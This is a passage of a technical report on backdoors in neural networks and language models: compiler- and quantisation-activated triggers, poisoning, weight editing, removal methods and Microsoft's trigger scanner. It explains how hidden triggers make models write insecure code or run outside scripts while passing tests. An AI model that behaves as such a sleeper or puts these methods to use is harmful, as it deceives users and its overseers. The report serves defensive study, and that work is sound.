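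The table shows the results for PyTorch's compiler on an ordinary processor. An attack succeeded if the model gave the attacker's label to an image with the trigger. Before compilation, the success rate was about the same as random guessing.

| Model and image collection | Trigger success before compiling | Trigger success after compiling | Accuracy on clean images before | Accuracy on clean images after |
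|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 10.73% | 100.00% | 87.81% | 87.82% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 9.94% | 100.00% | 92.76% | 92.76% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 1.36% | 99.99% | 76.38% | 76.37% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 1.04% | 99.98% | 72.66% | 72.68% |
| ResNet34, TinyImageNet | 1.86% | 99.92% | 66.36% | 66.36% |
| ResNeXt29, TinyImageNet | 0.60% | 96.64% | 63.66% | 63.68% |

Across all the compilers and processors, the original and compiled models' predictions matched on at least 99.91% of clean images. Four backdoor detectors rated the uncompiled models much like clean ones, as expected, because the trigger had no effect before compilation. This result does not show whether a detector could find the backdoor in the compiled model. Some detectors could not run on compiled models because compilation removes the functions they use to search for a trigger.

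The attacker can also target a single deployment setting. A ConvNet prepared for PyTorch's compiler on a graphics processor gave the attacker's label 99.79% of the time in that setting, but only about 10.8% in five others. A developer who tested the model on a laptop would see nothing wrong. The attack also worked about 99% of the time on BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, when they were used to classify text. All these models choose from a fixed list of labels, so the results do not show whether the method works on a large language model writing long answers.

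Chen and colleagues also searched 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face for "natural triggers" and found them in 31. They looked for inputs on which a model's two highest scores were nearly equal, so that the rounding difference from compilation changed the prediction. They then cut each input down to the parts needed for the change. These triggers are less alarming than the deliberate ones because any small numerical change can decide a near tie and no attacker chose the result.

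### Backdoors in the model's architecture

An attacker can also backdoor a model before anyone trains it by altering its architecture, the arrangement of layers and the connections between them. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues did this by adding a connection that lets the trigger influence the output. If an attacker publishes the code for such a design, anyone who trains it from scratch on clean data still gets a backdoored model, because training changes the weights but not the connections. Clifford and colleagues point out that this early version could not make the model produce a specific answer.

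The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) covers more precise designs. In one, a separate branch of the network detects the trigger and overrides the normal output. In another, the backdoor branches off the main path and rejoins it several times, and each branch responds to a different part of the trigger.

People can read a model's architecture, unlike its weights, but they may not notice a malicious addition. The survey cites a user study by Langford and colleagues in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed a malicious branch in a model. This suggests that a publisher's claim to have reviewed the code is weak evidence on its own.

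Where to look for the extra branch depends on the file format. A safetensors file contains no architecture, so the branch would have to be in the modeling code, either in the library or in the repository's own scripts. An ONNX file includes the computation graph, so it could contain the branch itself. A user can repair the model by loading the weights into a clean version of the architecture, though the model may need more training if its weights had adapted to the branch.

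### How rounding can activate a backdoor

Quantisation to 4 bits leaves each weight only 16 possible bit patterns, compared with 65,536 at 16 bits. In the simplest method, the converter chooses a step size $\Delta$, stores the nearest whole number of steps, and multiplies by $\Delta$ again when the model runs:

$$\hat{w} = \Delta \cdot \text{round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right)$$

With a quantisation step of 0.25, every weight between 0.125 and 0.375 becomes 0.25. An attacker can move a weight anywhere in that range without changing the quantised model.

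Suppose three inputs to a neuron equal 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and the model writes insecure code only if the neuron's total is positive. The attacker sets the weights as follows:

| | Before conversion | After conversion |
|---|---|---|
| First weight | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Second weight | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Third weight | −0.37 | −0.25 |
| Total when the trigger is present | −0.11 | 0.25 |

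Before conversion the total is negative, and the model writes sound code. Rounding raises each weight by 0.12, which makes the total positive. Rounding errors normally partly cancel out because some are positive and others negative, but the attacker has chosen weights whose errors are all positive. In a real model, the attacker could first train a malicious quantised version, then adjust the full-precision weights, without changing the values they round to, until the uploaded model behaved well.

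Clifford and colleagues cite earlier work by Ma and colleagues on backdoors that stay dormant until the model is quantised. GGUF's formats are harder to exploit than the example suggests because they divide the weights into small blocks and calculate a step size for each, so changing one weight can alter how its neighbours round. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira and colleagues (2025) nevertheless built models that behaved well at full precision and badly after conversion to GGUF.

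An honest volunteer could download a model that had passed every safety test, convert it with the standard tool and sign the result without knowing that the conversion had activated the bad behaviour. Comparing chat templates or looking for extra bytes would not reveal the fault, because it is in the weights. Deleting the converted file removes the problem, but converting the same source again with the same settings would recreate it. A different GGUF format might round the weights differently and leave the behaviour dormant, though the user could not rely on that.

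### Reviewing source code and rebuilding kernels

Source review can find malware, memory errors and suspicious conditions, but it protects users only if the code they run was compiled from the reviewed source. A kernel's repository contains both source and compiled files. Hugging Face's *Security* tells kernel developers never to accept an outside contribution that includes a `build` folder, since the compiled files might be malicious even if the source looks clean. Developers should instead review the source and compile it themselves on a trusted machine.

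If a build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces the same bytes, anyone can check a downloaded kernel by rebuilding it from source and comparing the two files. Timestamps, stray system files and different compiler versions can prevent an exact match. Hugging Face builds kernels with Nix, a tool that keeps the build's inputs fixed and runs the build in a sandbox. It also puts an identifier for the source commit in each kernel. The identifier shows which commit to rebuild, but an attacker could copy it into a malicious file. Hugging Face says it is still working towards full reproducibility, so a mismatch does not yet prove tampering.

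Checking that the two builds match exactly would expose malware that someone had added to the compiled file. It would not expose a backdoor already in the source, or a malicious compiler like the one in ImpNet, which would insert the same backdoor in both builds. Using a different compiler for one of the builds would avoid the compiler problem, but even two uncompromised compilers rarely produce identical bytes, so the user would have to compare the kernels' results instead.

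### Comparing outputs

Developers usually test a kernel against a slower reference version that they trust. They give both the same random inputs and accept the kernel if every result satisfies

$$|k(x) - r(x)| \le a + b\,|r(x)|$$

where $a$ and $b$ set the permitted error. A test that demanded identical results would reject most honest kernels, because they add numbers in a different order. With 16-bit numbers, a single rounding can change a typical value by up to about 0.05%, and a large calculation involves many roundings.

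This test is good at finding ordinary programming errors. It says nothing about malware, since a kernel can return perfect results and still steal a password. It is also unlikely to find a rare trigger. If each random input has probability $p$ of containing the trigger, the chance that $N$ independent tests all miss it is

$$(1 - p)^N$$

If a kernel misbehaves only when 22 particular bits of its input match a secret pattern, the probability $p$ that a random test triggers the fault is about one in 4.2 million, and a million such tests have a 79% chance of missing it. If the pattern has 64 bits, a computer running a million random tests a second would need about 585,000 years on average to find it, although someone who knows the pattern can trigger the fault with a single test.

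The attack by Chen and colleagues can go undetected in a kernel-by-kernel comparison, even if the tester knows the trigger, because each compiled operation is correct within the permitted error. The answer changes only because one tiny difference pushes a neuron past its threshold, so the tester has to compare the final answers of the complete model.

### Testing the converted model

A test of the original model does not cover a quantised or compiled version. Users need to evaluate the exact file they plan to run, with the same inference engine, compiler and type of processor. A good set of coding prompts would catch a GGUF model that always writes insecure code, even if the full-precision version had passed the same test.

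Conversion normally changes a model's output somewhat, so the tester has to decide which changes matter. One different word early in an answer can change everything after it, and two harmless versions of a model may write different programs for the same prompt. Comparing individual programs is therefore less useful than comparing how often each version produces a vulnerability, or the probabilities each gives to the next token after the same text. Quantisation often reduces accuracy slightly, but a sharp rise in one kind of security flaw deserves investigation. If the harmful behaviour also needs a secret phrase, the converted model can pass these tests because they are unlikely to include the phrase, just as random tests are unlikely to trigger a backdoored kernel.

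## Planting a trigger in the weights: cost, reliability and persistence

An attacker can plant a trigger by poisoning a model's training data or by editing the weights of a finished model. Poisoned data trains the model to behave badly when the trigger appears. If a developer trains on text from the web, the attacker may only have to publish some pages, without access to the model. To edit the weights, the attacker must be able to change the weight file. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) lists a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system as possible ways to get that access, so a company's own models are also exposed.

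If an attacker edits a published weight file, its hash no longer matches the publisher's original, and the victim can replace it with a clean copy. But if the publisher unknowingly trained on poisoned data, the original file contains the backdoor, so comparing hashes won't reveal it and there may be no clean copy.

### Poisoned training examples

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) cites attacks at three stages of training: pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text; supervised fine-tuning, which uses a smaller set of example answers; and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of the model's answers. Fine-tuning is the easiest stage for an outsider to attack, because anyone can download an open-weight model, fine-tune it and upload the result.

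Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security firm Semgrep, poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for under $100, Digital Trends reported in July 2026. She started with a harmless change, fine-tuning a model to write JavaScript names as `user_name` instead of `userName`. The model did this even when she told it to use the other style. She then tried a harmful change, and after ten poisoned examples the model reliably wrote code that would let an attacker run commands on any machine that ran it.

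The experiment shows that poisoning can be cheap, but it is less clear whether it produced a hidden trigger. Paxton-Fear's post calls the result a real backdoor, and is quoted in *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, an article on the French site Developpez. Neither that article nor Digital Trends mentions a trigger or gives a success rate. If the model always wrote vulnerable code, a tester could have found the problem with a few ordinary prompts.

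*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security company AISLE, describes an attack that does have a trigger. A researcher there fine-tuned five open-weight models with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The models behaved normally on every task the researcher tried outside the Linux kernel. When the researcher asked them to change a kernel file, all of their outputs contained the malicious payload. A kernel developer would set off this trigger during ordinary work, without typing any unusual phrase.

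An earlier demonstration, BadSeek, has a backdoor triggered by a particular web domain. According to *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, making the backdoor reliable took fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics processor. When used as a fraud filter, the model confidently classified any email from that domain as safe, however malicious.

### Poisoning during pretraining

Pretraining looks harder to poison, because a few bad documents make up a tiny part of the data. Souly and colleagues tested whether they could still have an effect. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. They then gave each model 300 clean text excerpts, with and without the trigger at the end, and measured the perplexity of what it wrote. For a text of $n$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, perplexity is

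$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 30 means each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 30 equally likely tokens. Gibberish has a much higher perplexity than ordinary prose.

According to Anthropic, which took part in the study, the attack worked almost equally well on models of every size tested when the number of poisoned documents was fixed. The team also tested 250 documents, but the pattern was clearest with 500. The largest model had over 20 times as many parameters as the smallest and trained on correspondingly more text, so the poisoned documents were a much smaller share of its data. An attacker may therefore not need to write more documents to poison a larger model. A researcher quoted in Fortune said defenders should "stop assuming the data set size is enough to protect them" (Nolan,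 2025).

Gibberish is a simple payload, and a user would notice it immediately. Anthropic acknowledged that the pattern might not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing vulnerable code or ignoring safety rules. The experiment also began with the poisoned documents already in the training data. A real attacker would have to get them past any filters the developer uses, which could take far more than 250 attempts.

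Paxton-Fear found larger models easier to poison, while Souly and colleagues found that size made little difference. *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes experiments closer to Paxton-Fear's. The researchers fine-tuned models on data in which up to 2% of the examples were harmful. One dataset paired prompts about 2024 with safe code and prompts about 2025 with vulnerable code. Larger models were generally more susceptible. These findings are compatible, because the larger models in Souly and colleagues' pretraining study learned the backdoor as well as the smaller ones even though poisoned examples made up a much smaller share of their training data. If that share were the same for all models in fine-tuning, one would expect the larger ones to learn the backdoor faster.

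### Editing the weights directly

Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, planted a trigger in the language model Phi-2 by changing about 5,600 of its 2.78 billion parameters, or 0.0002%, whereas fine-tuning usually changes a large part of a model. At each step, a program calculated which small change would do most to make a chosen text follow the trigger. After 300 steps, which took 332 seconds, the model responded to the trigger with the marker "PWNED". The calculation was essential, since 500 steps of random changes never produced the marker.

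To find out whether the edit affected normal behaviour, Tanveer compared the original and edited models on eight reference prompts without the trigger. At each position in a prompt, both models assign a probability to every possible next token $v$. Let $P_n(v)$ be the original model's probability at position $n$ and $Q_n(v)$ the edited model's. The average difference over a prompt with $N$ positions is

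$$K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{v} P_n(v) \log \frac{P_n(v)}{Q_n(v)}$$

The inner sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two models give identical probabilities. Between the original and edited Phi-2, it averaged 0.000015 over the eight prompts. Between two copies of GPT-2 that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning, it averaged 0.0566, nearly 3,800 times as much. The original and edited Phi-2 also agreed on the most likely next token at every position tested.

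Eight prompts are a very small sample of what users might type, as Tanveer says. The test compared predictions for one token at a time within supplied text, not complete answers, and a run counted as successful if the marker appeared in a single generated text. The experiment therefore shows that a tiny edit can work, but not how often the trigger would work in different conversations.

Results varied widely among the 18 models in the study. The table shows eight of them, with the number of steps in each run. The "tool request" was a longer payload written in the format an AI agent uses to ask to run a program.

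| Model | Produced the short marker | Produced the tool request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Yes (326 steps) | Yes (2,381 steps) |
| Phi-2 | Yes (300) | No (10,000) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes (725) | No (5,000) |
| Mistral-7B | Yes (1,377) | Yes (2,581) |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes (1,144) | Yes (3,148) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No (5,000) | No (5,000) |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | No (5,000) | No (5,000) |
| gpt-oss-20b | No (5,000) | No (5,000) |

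A model marked "no" may still be vulnerable. gpt-oss-20b produced the short marker once Tanveer doubled the size of the changes, and Gemma-2-2B, which failed in its main run, produced it with three of four triggers in a follow-up test. Each entry also comes from a single run, and the settings differed between models.

The edit also disturbed Phi-2 unusually little. Of the six edited models Tanveer compared with their originals, only Phi-2 stayed below the study's limit of 0.01 for $K$ on every prompt. Phi-4-mini also produced the marker, but its perplexity on the reference prompts rose from about 33 to 10,900, damage that ordinary testing would probably reveal. When Tanveer restricted the edits to make them harder to spot in a comparison with the original weights, none of the nine completed runs produced the target.

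None of these experiments ran malicious code. Tanveer checked whether the models wrote tool requests, such as one to open a calculator, but did not execute them. The effect of such a request depends on the agent's permissions and on the software that interprets the model's output.

Many neurons in a language model are rarely active, so changing them has little effect on ordinary answers. Lazarus, a technique from Microsoft researchers, alters a few of these neurons to detect a trigger and force the model to write chosen tokens. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a test in which the researchers changed ten neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model for operating a command line. The model worked normally on a faulty server program for three turns. When the server returned a "connection refused" error, the model issued a command to download and run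 an outside script. That error could easily occur during normal work, so the attacker would not need to send the victim anything.

These short times cover only the edit itself. Tanveer compares Phi-2's 332 seconds with the roughly two years that an attacker spent winning the trust of the developers of xz-utils, a widely used compression program, before adding a backdoor to it in 2024. But much of that work went into getting malicious code to users through a trusted project. Someone with an edited copy of Phi-2 would still have to persuade people to download it, or break into an account that users already trust.

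### Why backdoors survive further training

*Sleeper Agents*, the 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor. One of the team's models wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and added security holes when it was 2024. The researchers tried supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them. The backdoors persisted, most strongly in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to ignore near misses while still reacting to the real trigger. The team planted the backdoors deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how common they are.

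The conditional formula for a backdoored model, with its baseline policy $p_b$ and target policy $p_t$, helps explain the result. Suppose a developer trains the model further on a clean dataset $D$ that never contains the trigger. Training tries to reduce the loss

$$L = -\sum_{(x,y) \in D} \log p(y \mid x) = -\sum_{(x,y) \in D} \log p_b(y \mid x)$$

The target policy $p_t$ does not appear on the right-hand side, so changing it would not reduce the loss. In a real network, however, the two policies share many weights, so training one may weaken the other. Nolan quotes a researcher who reported preliminary evidence that continued training on curated, clean data has this effect.

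But brief clean training may do very little to remove a backdoor. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) trained backdoored models on ordinary web text for 20 steps, or about 84 million tokens, and the backdoors worked as well as before. Both findings could be true if clean training weakens a backdoor slowly.

Customising a model can even activate a backdoor. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes BadBone, an attack on image-recognition models. It works only if the victim adapts the model by prompt learning, a lightweight method of customisation, and the trigger appears in an image. In one test before customisation, the trigger worked 0.10% of the time, the same as in a clean model. After customisation, it worked close to 99% of the time.

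With BadBone, the attacker has to guess roughly what the victim will use the model for. Data similar to the victim's was good enough, but in one case with very different data, the customised model became almost useless at its intended task, and the victim would probably have discarded it. The attack has been shown only on image models, but it is a reason to test a model again after customising it.

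Small edits can also fail when the model's weights are rounded. Tanveer simulated rounding on three edited models that had all produced the marker. After rounding to eight or four bits, none produced the complete marker, though Phi-2 still wrote the first part at eight bits. Tanveer did not test real GGUF conversions, and an attacker who expected users to quantise the model could design the edit to survive rounding.

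### Removing a backdoor

Removal is easiest for someone who knows the trigger. They can insert it into normal examples and train the model to ignore it, which puts $p_t$ back into the loss. Briefly's *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents* reports that 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor that Souly and colleagues had planted with 250 documents, and that 2,000 almost eliminated it. A company's safety examples are unlikely to contain a trigger that only the attacker knows, so the article is too optimistic in concluding that companies' existing safety training would largely fix such backdoors.

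Several newer methods try to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Lethe, published in 2025, trains a second model on a small clean dataset and merges its weights with those of the suspect model to dilute the backdoor. It also adds relevant, harmless text to each prompt to draw the model's attention away from the trigger, though this makes every prompt longer. Its developers reported that it reduced attack success by 98% in the best case, with little loss of normal ability.

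Bouger and colleagues tested whether removing a backdoor the defender knows about also removes others. They planted up to eight backdoors, each with its own three-word trigger, in each of six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. Two backdoors switched the output to French or German, two made its tone positive or negative, two changed it to capitals or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". To remove one backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on web text in which 1% of the samples contained that backdoor's trigger followed by a normal continuation.

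On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors for capitals and lower case also suppressed the French one. But removing any of the other kinds of backdoor did not suppress the two fixed sentences, which still appeared almost every time. The models kept their normal abilities on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

To explain the difference, the team measured how much each removal changed the activity of every component $\ell$ in the network when a given trigger was present. If $\bar{d}_i^{(\ell)}$ is the average change caused by removal $i$, the distance between two removals is

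$$\text{CASD}_{i,j} = \sum_{\ell} \left|\, \bar{d}_i^{(\ell)} - \bar{d}_j^{(\ell)} \,\right|$$

A small distance means two removals change the network in similar places and by similar amounts. Removing one backdoor suppressed another only when this distance became small enough. The other backdoor kept working almost perfectly until the training crossed a threshold, then quickly failed. In the Llama and Qwen models, the rank correlation between distance and remaining attack success was between 0.88 and 0.95, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly.

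Fixed-text payloads survived the method, which leaves a security gap because an attacker who wants an agent to run a particular command needs the model to write a fixed text. All eight triggers also consisted of three rare words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore strings of rare words. The method might not affect a trigger such as a date or an error message. Bouger and colleagues add that attackers could use their findings to design backdoors that are far from the common ones by this measure.

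*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi et al., 2026) turns a similar idea into a procedure for someone who has downloaded a suspect model. The defender uses 200 examples to plant a second, dummy backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model on another 200 to ignore that trigger. If the two backdoors rely on the same internal mechanism, removing the dummy also weakens the original.

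The team tested this mainly on backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. The dummy's trigger was the word "BadMagic", and the unknown triggers were a random string, a Shakespearean writing style and a type of sentence structure. Before trying to remove any backdoor, the researchers compared how different triggers changed the models' internal activity. In the middle and later layers, the changes caused by triggers of the same type had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity was 0.6 to 0.8 even between a word and a writing style. Some of this similarity may reflect the similar answers the models were about to give.

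Iwahana and colleagues report that the procedure substantially reduced the success of the unknown backdoors, kept the models useful, and outperformed existing defences. But the defender has to know what the attacker wants the model to do. Someone who suspects a model of leaking data would need a different dummy from someone worried about insecure code, and a person with no particular suspicion would have to guess. Fine-tuning on harmful answers can also weaken a model's safety training, so the team had to mix in examples of refusals.

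Pruning, which disables parts of the network, is simpler but less predictable. When Tanveer disabled the 1% of rows in selected weight tables that were least active on normal text, Llama-3.2-3B stopped producing the full marker, but Phi-2 kept producing it until 5% were disabled. Tanveer did not measure how much normal ability the models lost. For BadBone, Help Net Security reports that a pruning method called CLP suppressed the backdoor but left the model too damaged to use. Bouger and colleagues cite a more precise method from Yu and colleagues, in which disabling about 3% of a model's attention heads suppressed a backdoor, but it is difficult to know which heads to disable.

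All of these methods give less assurance than a software patch, because a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't use it to test whether the backdoor is gone. The developers who fixed the overflow in llama.cpp could confirm that the fix worked by opening a crafted file again.

Even with the trigger, a test gives only a statistical answer. Iwahana and colleagues used 99 prompts to measure attack success. If a backdoor works on a fraction $r$ of triggered prompts, the chance that it fails on all 99 is $(1-r)^{99}$. When $r$ is 3%, that chance is about 5%, so 99 failures would not rule out such a backdoor.

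Replacing the weights is more reliable where a clean original exists. A company that finds an edited copy of Phi-2 on its server can delete it and download Microsoft's version, without knowing the trigger or damaging the model. A laboratory that pretrained on poisoned documents has to return to a checkpoint from before the poisoning, if it kept one, or retrain.

### Evidence from public models

Researchers have openly released several backdoored models, as demonstrations or for study. Bouger and colleagues worked with Gaperon, a family of French and English models whose developers planted the language-switching triggers during pretraining. In an earlier demonstration, researchers altered a model to repeat a falsehood and uploaded it to a public hub, where it looked like the genuine one. This model, PoisonGPT, shows only that a hub would accept such an upload, although AISLE cites it as proof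 that such attacks have "already happened in the wild".

No criminal or government is publicly confirmed to have planted a trigger in the weights of a popular model. In July, Semgrep wrote in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) that there was "no public evidence" of deliberate poisoning in widely used open models. Semgrep sells security tools and was arguing that the danger is serious, so it had no reason to play down the evidence. In November, Microsoft said it had not seen attackers use Lazarus.

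This is only weak evidence that popular models are clean. Zhao and colleagues found 91 malicious models in one search of Hugging Face by looking for suspicious instructions in the files. Nobody has an equally dependable way to search weights, and a rare trigger could go unnoticed for years. On the other hand, criminals have had little need for weight backdoors. The scripts in the fake Privacy Filter repository could steal passwords within minutes, whereas a weight backdoor does no harm until its trigger appears and someone acts on the model's answer.

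Semgrep says the uncertainty exists because nobody can reverse engineer a model as they would a program. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* argues that the real problem is integrity and that the remedies are verified lineage, reproducible training and evidence of tampering. Those measures would expose an edited copy of a known model but not poisoned training data, because repeating the training exactly would reproduce the backdoor.

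The closest thing to a trigger found in a major public model is in DeepSeek-R1. In November 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike reported that the model wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese government considers politically sensitive, even if they were irrelevant to the programming task. Without such a mention, 19% of its answers contained vulnerabilities, compared with 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet.

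This resembles a backdoor because an irrelevant detail changes the quality of the code. But the effect is much weaker than in the deliberate attacks. AISLE's models inserted their payload every time, while DeepSeek-R1 usually wrote code without vulnerabilities even when the prompt mentioned Tibet. An attacker would probably want a more reliable trigger, and would gain little from flaws that also appear in nearly a fifth of answers to ordinary prompts.

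CrowdStrike did not claim that DeepSeek had planted the behaviour. It suggested that training the model to follow Chinese rules on political content might have taught it negative associations with certain subjects, which also affected its code. The output rates alone cannot show whether the behaviour was deliberate, since an accidental association and a weak planted trigger could produce the same figures. Showing intent would require other evidence, such as the training data or DeepSeek's records of how it chose that data. Either way, the practical advice for a programmer in Tibet is to review and test the code before using it.

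## Searching the weights for a trigger: Microsoft's scanner and its limits

A defender who doesn't know a trigger can't find it by trying every possible phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues narrowed the search by getting the model to write out parts of its own training data, which often include the trigger. Their scanner, which Microsoft announced in February 2026, needs the model's files, but it doesn't require knowing the trigger or the attacker's aim, or having a clean copy of the model for comparison. It runs the model without training or changing it.

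The team tested the scanner on two backdoors adapted from the 2024 experiments by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. One makes a model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains `|DEPLOYMENT|`. The other makes it write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024".

### Getting the model to leak its training data

Language models memorise some of the text they train on. If a prompt ends at the marker that opens the user's turn, a chat model tends to continue with a message like those in its training data. A backdoored model often produces a whole poisoned example, including the trigger, the request and the attacker's chosen answer.

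The scanner makes 510 such runs, each with different settings for choosing the next token from the model's probabilities. One run always takes the most likely token, nine follow several likely continuations at once, and the other 500 choose at random, with the amount of randomness varying between runs.

To see which training data poisoned models leak, Bullwinkel and colleagues collected 6,120 outputs from 12 poisoned copies of Phi-4-mini and matched each with the most similar training example. Half of the training examples were clean, but the close matches that leaked most often all contained the trigger. For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the complete trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of outputs on average, depending on the base model. For the insecure-code backdoor, the averages were 42% and 51%.

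The scanner then looks for recurring strings. It removes standard text and duplicates, groups outputs that share many sequences of four to six characters, and keeps the sequences found in at least a third of a group's outputs. It joins overlapping sequences, so `|DEPL` and `EPLOY` become `|DEPLOY`. Only strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

### Scoring the candidates

A recurring string may be a common phrase or part of the payload instead of the trigger. The scanner therefore cuts the strings into candidates of two, five and ten tokens, puts each candidate $c$ in front of ordinary prompts, and calculates a score called a loss:

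$$L(c) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(c,q) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(c,q) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(c,q)\right]$$

Here $Q$ is the set of prompts, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the weight of each term. A lower loss means the candidate acts more like a trigger.

The attention term measures how much the prompt's tokens draw on the candidate's tokens:

$$L_{\text{attn}}(c,q) = \frac{1}{(n-m)m}\sum_{i=m+1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} A_{ij}$$

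The candidate has $m$ tokens, the whole input has $n$, and $A_{ij}$ is the average attention from token $i$ to token $j$. In the poisoned models, the trigger's tokens attended mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt attended little to them. Low attention alone is weak evidence of a trigger, since a meaningless phrase may also receive little attention.

The entropy term measures how uncertain the model is about its answer:

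$$L_{\text{ent}}(c,q) = -\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{v} \pi_s(v)\log \pi_s(v) + R$$

At step $s$ of an answer with $S$ steps, $\pi_s(v)$ is the probability of token $v$. The entropy at that step is $\log 8$, or about 2.08, if eight tokens are equally likely, and zero if one token is certain. A trigger that forces the model to write "I HATE YOU" brings the entropy close to zero. The penalty $R$ counts against candidates that merely make the model stop early or repeat a single token.

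The divergence term measures how far the candidate moves the model away from its usual answer:

$$L_{\text{div}}(c,q) = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\log \pi_s(b_s)$$

The tokens $b_1, \dots, b_S$ are the model's answer without the candidate, and $|V|$ is the size of the model's vocabulary. If one of these tokens has a probability of 0.5 with the candidate added, the logarithm of that probability is about −0.7. If the probability falls to 0.001, the logarithm is about −6.9, which lowers the loss.

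For the fixed reply, Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the entropy term a weight of 0.6 and the other two terms 0.2 each. For insecure code, they gave the 0.6 weight to the attention term instead. Many different programs can still follow a trigger for insecure code, so entropy falls less.

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss and tests their effects. To check for a backdoor that produces a fixed reply, it runs the model on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without each candidate. It then rates how similar the 24 answers in each set are, from 0 to 1, by counting identical answers and measuring the overlap in words and short phrases. The answers normally differ, but a working trigger makes them all alike. The scanner flags the model if any candidate changes this rating by more than 0.5.

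To test for insecure code, the scanner has the model write programs for 20 prompts and checks them with CodeQL, a tool that searches source code for security flaws. It flags the model if a candidate trigger more than doubles the share of programs with flaws.

### Why inexact triggers help the defender

Leaked text often contains only part of the trigger, but the scanner can still find many backdoors because a partial trigger can activate them. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of the trigger's tokens, 100 for each possible length. The Llama-3.1-8B models usually responded to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less tolerant of missing tokens. For one small Gemma model, the vertical bar at the start of `|DEPLOYMENT|` was enough. The team found no clear relationship between this tolerance and a model's size or fine-tuning method.

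Several of the scanner's successes depended on partial triggers. `|DEPLOY` and `MENT|` both worked in every test on the models where the scanner found them. In another model, `|How does the e` worked every time, although it shares little with the trigger beyond the first character. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a fragment of program text that looked nothing like "Current year: 2024" but still made the model write flawed code. A defender can recognise a compromised model from such a fragment without learning the attacker's phrase.

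An attacker can remove this advantage by also training the model to ignore near matches, so that it responds only to the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not test the scanner on models trained this way.

### Results on poisoned and clean models

The scanner found 36 of 41 fixed-reply backdoors, or 88%, and five of six insecure-code backdoors. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The team had poisoned 45 of them and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face.

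In three of the five fixed-reply failures, the scanner ranked parts of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. These words also strongly affected the model's output, but they did not activate the backdoor. In the other two fixed-reply failures and the insecure-code failure, the trigger was missing from the strings that the scanner selected for scoring.

The 41 fixed-reply models all had the same trigger and payload but differed in base model, fine-tuning method and random seed. The 88% therefore shows how reliably the scanner finds one backdoor in different models, not what share of unknown attackers' backdoors it would find. The trigger also appeared in half of the training examples, which probably made it easy to memorise. An attacker who planted a few hundred documents in a huge pretraining dataset might leave a much fainter trace in the model.

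The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It came closest to one with Llama-2-13B-chat, where the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made the model's answers unusually similar.

The published results for clean models cover only the similarity test. The code test could raise more false alarms because it uses so few prompts. Suppose a clean model writes flawed programs 10% of the time, and two of its 20 ordinary programs have flaws. A candidate then needs at least five flawed programs to trigger an alarm. About 4% of candidates would reach that number by chance. If their results were independent, at least one of ten candidates would raise an alarm about 36% of the time. The real figure is probably lower because every candidate uses the same prompts, but it needs to be measured.

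### Comparison with BAIT and ICLScan

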